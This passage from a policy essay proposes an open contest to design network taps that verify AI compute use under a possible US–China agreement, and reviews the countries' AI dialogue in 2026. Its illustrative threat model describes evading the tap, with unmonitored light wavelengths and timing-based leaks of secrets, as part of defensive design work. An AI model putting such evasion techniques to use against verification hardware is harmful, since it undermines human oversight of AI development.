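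Two of the paper's historical examples are more encouraging. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. This was possible partly because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. Rivals have therefore agreed before on what an instrument may record and let the host country check it, though the instrument was on an aircraft that left after the flight.

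Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the available methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It treats mutually trusted research as a separate subject and says that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take testing and talks with public authorities and companies. A competition could provide some of that testing, but only the authorities can allow the devices into a data centre.

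### An illustration: a contest for a network tap

Nobody has proposed the contest below, and all its figures are invented. It illustrates what organizers would have to settle before the first entry arrives. The contest is for a network tap of the kind used in tap-and-recompute.

The *threat model* defines who the attackers are and what they may do. Half of them play a dishonest host, who controls the building, the power and both ends of the fibre, and may keep the tap for 30 days. They win if they send a file chosen by the judges across the fibre without leaving its hash in the record, perhaps by using a wavelength of light that the tap does not detect. Hiding a message inside permitted traffic would not count, because recomputation is meant to catch that.

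The other attackers play a dishonest verifier. They may alter the tap before delivery but can't enter the building afterwards. The judges put a secret 128-bit number in the traffic, and these attackers win if they read it from outside without the host noticing. For instance, they could make the tap send a hash slightly early to signal a 0 and slightly late to signal a 1. Anyone can check either kind of win, as anyone could check the keys recovered from HAWK-256.

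The interface fixes everything on which two independently built taps must agree:

- The fibre carries 10 gigabits per second, and a batch is one million bytes, so a full link produces 1,250 batches a second.
- Each batch yields two 32-byte hashes, one SHA-256 and one SM3. That makes 80,000 bytes a second, or about 2.5 terabytes a year, which fits on one hard drive.
- Hashes leave at fixed ticks of a clock that the host supplies. Without this rule, the early-or-late trick could leak the 128-bit number in about a tenth of a second.
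- The tap copies light through a passive splitter, so the link keeps working if the tap loses power. The verifier therefore gets no off switch.

Attackers get something new to work on in each round.

| Stage | Length | What attackers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Draft rules | 4 months | The threat model and interface, to criticize |
| Round 1 | 8 months | Specifications, source code and a simulator |
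| Round 2 | 8 months | Up to ten designs, running on field-programmable gate arrays |
| Round 3 | 12 months | Four finalists, with 100 finished taps of each |
| Decision | 2 months | The judges' draft reasons |

Teams may repair their designs between rounds. Any change after Round 3 would reopen the public review for six months.

Fifty of each finalist's 100 taps, chosen by lot, go to the attackers. Another 40 go to laboratories that dismantle them, and the remaining ten go into sealed storage. Each team also supplies some weakened taps without a protective casing, so that people with modest equipment can practise on them.

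Before the laboratories receive their taps, a separate team secretly plants ten flaws. Suppose the laboratories find eight of the ten, along with 12 flaws that the team did not plant. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, there were about 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 real flaws, and about three remain. This estimate is too low if a real saboteur hides flaws better than the team does, which is likely. The test would still show how good the laboratories are at finding flaws, which no cipher contest has measured.

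The competition would pay for $3 million of attacks on each finalist, and anyone in the world could claim a $500,000 bounty for a successful attack. Equal budgets would keep a design from seeming weaker just because it attracted more attacks. The paid attacks would cost $12 million in all, near the bottom of Petrie and Aarne's range for developing flexHEG.

Intelligence agencies may attack the designs but may not submit or judge them. The organizers publish the name of every agency employee who advises them, so that nobody has to sue to get the names. In 1997, NIST and the NSA could not solve the problem of what to do about a weakness that an agency wants to keep secret. To address this, each state may remove one finalist without giving a reason, and at least two finalists will always be left. A state can then remove a design it knows to be weak, and the other side can't be sure whether it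 knew of a weakness.

The decision rule has to be just as explicit. A tap fails if anyone has achieved a win against it, unless its designers have repaired the flaw and the attackers have retested it. A separate panel of judges from each state must confirm that the remaining taps have passed. The passing tap with the fewest logic gates wins, as counted by a program that the organizers name at the start. Counting gates is a crude way to choose, but small designs are easier to inspect, and a fixed count prevents the kind of argument that NIST had over Kyber-512. If no tap passes, the contest ends without a winner, and organizers who can't accept that outcome will be under pressure to approve something unsafe.

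### Flaws that a state keeps to itself

A state could find a flaw during the contest, say nothing and exploit it once both sides have installed the winning design. The $500,000 bounty would not tempt an intelligence agency to disclose the flaw. People who knew about differential cryptanalysis kept it secret for years, so there is no reason to think that a three-year contest would reveal every secret attack.

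Organizers can influence how soon someone else finds the same flaw. If outsiders have a 20% chance of finding it each year, it has a 51% chance of staying secret for three years. At 50% a year, that falls to about 13%. AI models should raise the yearly chance. Anthropic's two cipher attacks cost $100,000 each. At that price, a finalist's $3 million would pay for 30 such searches, although searching a circuit for flaws may be harder or easier than attacking a cipher.

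Agencies can also use AI, and may have better models or know about attacks that AI companies have not published. AI-assisted review therefore helps most against flaws that moderately good models can find, and much less against a state with privileged access to the best models. The organizers could reduce this imbalance by running the same models on every design and publishing the complete results.

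Putting two different taps on the same fibre is a better safeguard, because a host that knows a secret flaw in one still has to get its file past the other.

### Expensive laboratories

Examining a chip properly takes an electron microscope and someone who knows how to grind silicon. If only a few wealthy laboratories can take part, the contest will be more like the private review of SKIPJACK than the open AES competition.

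Organizers can separate the expensive laboratory work from the searching. A laboratory in each country could photograph taps from the same batch and publish all the pictures for thousands of people to search, as Dorschel and colleagues did on a small scale. AI models could do much of the searching, but they can't speed up the grinding or tell apart cells that look identical.

Outsiders could also work on real devices remotely if each country had a test site like Lucid Computing's that was open to anyone who registered. People without a laboratory could then try sending unusual traffic through a tap. Drilling into the tap's casing or probing its circuits would still require someone on site. This objection is only partly answered, because the physical defences will get far less public testing than the software.

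### Time

AES took just over four years from the formal call to the standard, and the first post-quantum standards took nearly eight. An AI agreement might be urgent long before a competition on that schedule produced anything.

Some of that time is avoidable. ZUC went from request to final report in just over two years, and a tap needs no new mathematics. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that, with serious effort, states could verify data centres within a few years using hardware built for narrow purposes. The contest can also start before there is an agreement to verify, which may affect what that agreement can cover. The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests, the one category that needed intrusive verification, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

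AI would shorten some rounds. Judging by how quickly reviewers went through China's NGCC candidates, Round 1 might shrink from eight months to three or four. Round 3 would shrink much less, because factories still need months to make chips and laboratories still have to take them apart. Checking AI-generated attacks is also slow, so finding attacks faster may only lengthen the queue of those waiting to be checked.

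A shorter review also leaves less time for someone to find a new kind of attack, like the one that broke SIKE. If the organizers hurry, they should treat the winner as provisional, keep the bounty open and require data centres to install taps so that both sides can easily replace them.

### Help for evaders

Publishing a tap's full design would show cheats exactly what they had to defeat, but keeping it secret would mainly hinder people who have no tap to study and no data centre to hide. The host is the potential cheat that matters most, and it has the tap in its own building and the resources to study it.

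Keeping the design secret somewhat delays attacks on a device that has to protect a signing key, such as a flexHEG enclosure. In tap-and-recompute, the secret is the verifier's choice of samples, which the verifier doesn't make until after the traffic has passed. The tap is therefore a much better subject for an open competition than the enclosure.

### Who could run it

NIST has the most experience, but China would have reason to distrust an American agency that takes advice from the NSA. Recent events at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the government, are another concern. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the White House forced out CAISI's new leader in April 2026 after four days because he had once worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its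 evaluations temporarily. An open competition depends on publishing, so it should have a host that a government can't stop from publishing partway through a round.

ISO belongs to neither rival, and its experts have rejected both American and Russian ciphers. But those experts are used to judging finished proposals, and running a contest would also take money, laboratories and staff. ISO's members vote, so a majority could approve a tap over the objection of the state that had to install it. Bucknall and colleagues write that governments and companies tend to use standards bodies to advance their own interests, but that serious misuse is the exception.

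A neutral country seems more useful as a place to draw lots and store sealed units than as the host of the competition. A neutral host could keep both rivals' agencies out of the organizers' offices, but few small countries have enough specialized laboratories, and each rival would suspect the other of pressuring the host or spying on it.

The most practical choice may be for NIST and ICCS to run separate national contests with a shared interface. Each country would choose a tap by its own rules and let the other's experts attack it. A data centre would then put both winning taps on the same fibre, and their hashes would have to match. This resembles ISO's cryptographic standards, where states agree on a common text and keep their own implementations.

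Two linked contests also suit the politics better than a joint one. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) thinks that binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. He recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and learns what the other is doing. Two linked contests would fit that description, though he was not writing about hardware contests, and neither side would have to trust the other's judges.

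The arrangement has drawbacks. Two ordinary half-and-half splitters in a row leave only a quarter of the light for the servers, so the interface must limit how much light each tap may take. The states must also decide what to do when the hashes differ. They could replay the host's stored traffic through sealed spare taps of both designs. A small group still has to negotiate the interface, which can't be settled within either contest alone.

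### The US–China dialogue

That group would need a mandate from both governments, and the obvious place to get one is the AI dialogue they agreed to at the Beijing summit in May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, during the summit, described a planned protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Asia Society notes that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no statement of its own.

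China and the US held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for such warnings and to hold another session in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI".

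The warning channel is much like the hotline Berson had in mind, and it has few explicit requirements. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

Verification hardware does not appear in the published plans for the November session. Bessent said the session would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before release. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary that cites people close to the negotiations, lists risk grading, rules for reporting incidents and a larger role for other countries. On November 24 Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. His article still described the session as due that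 month, and neither government appears to have announced since that it took place.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that when the two leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. They announced no way to check this, and a network tap would help little. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes a disagreement that would make a new international body unlikely to host a competition.

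IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together. Asia Society doubts that either government is ready. CAISI has the expertise but no power to regulate, and China has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of advanced models. An earlier dialogue, which began in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue under the next American president.

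A 34-month contest that began in early 2027 would end in late 2029, after the next American president had taken office. Two national contests would be less vulnerable to a change of government than a joint one, because either country could finish its own if the other lost interest. Only the interface would need both governments at once, and a few engineers could probably draft it in months.
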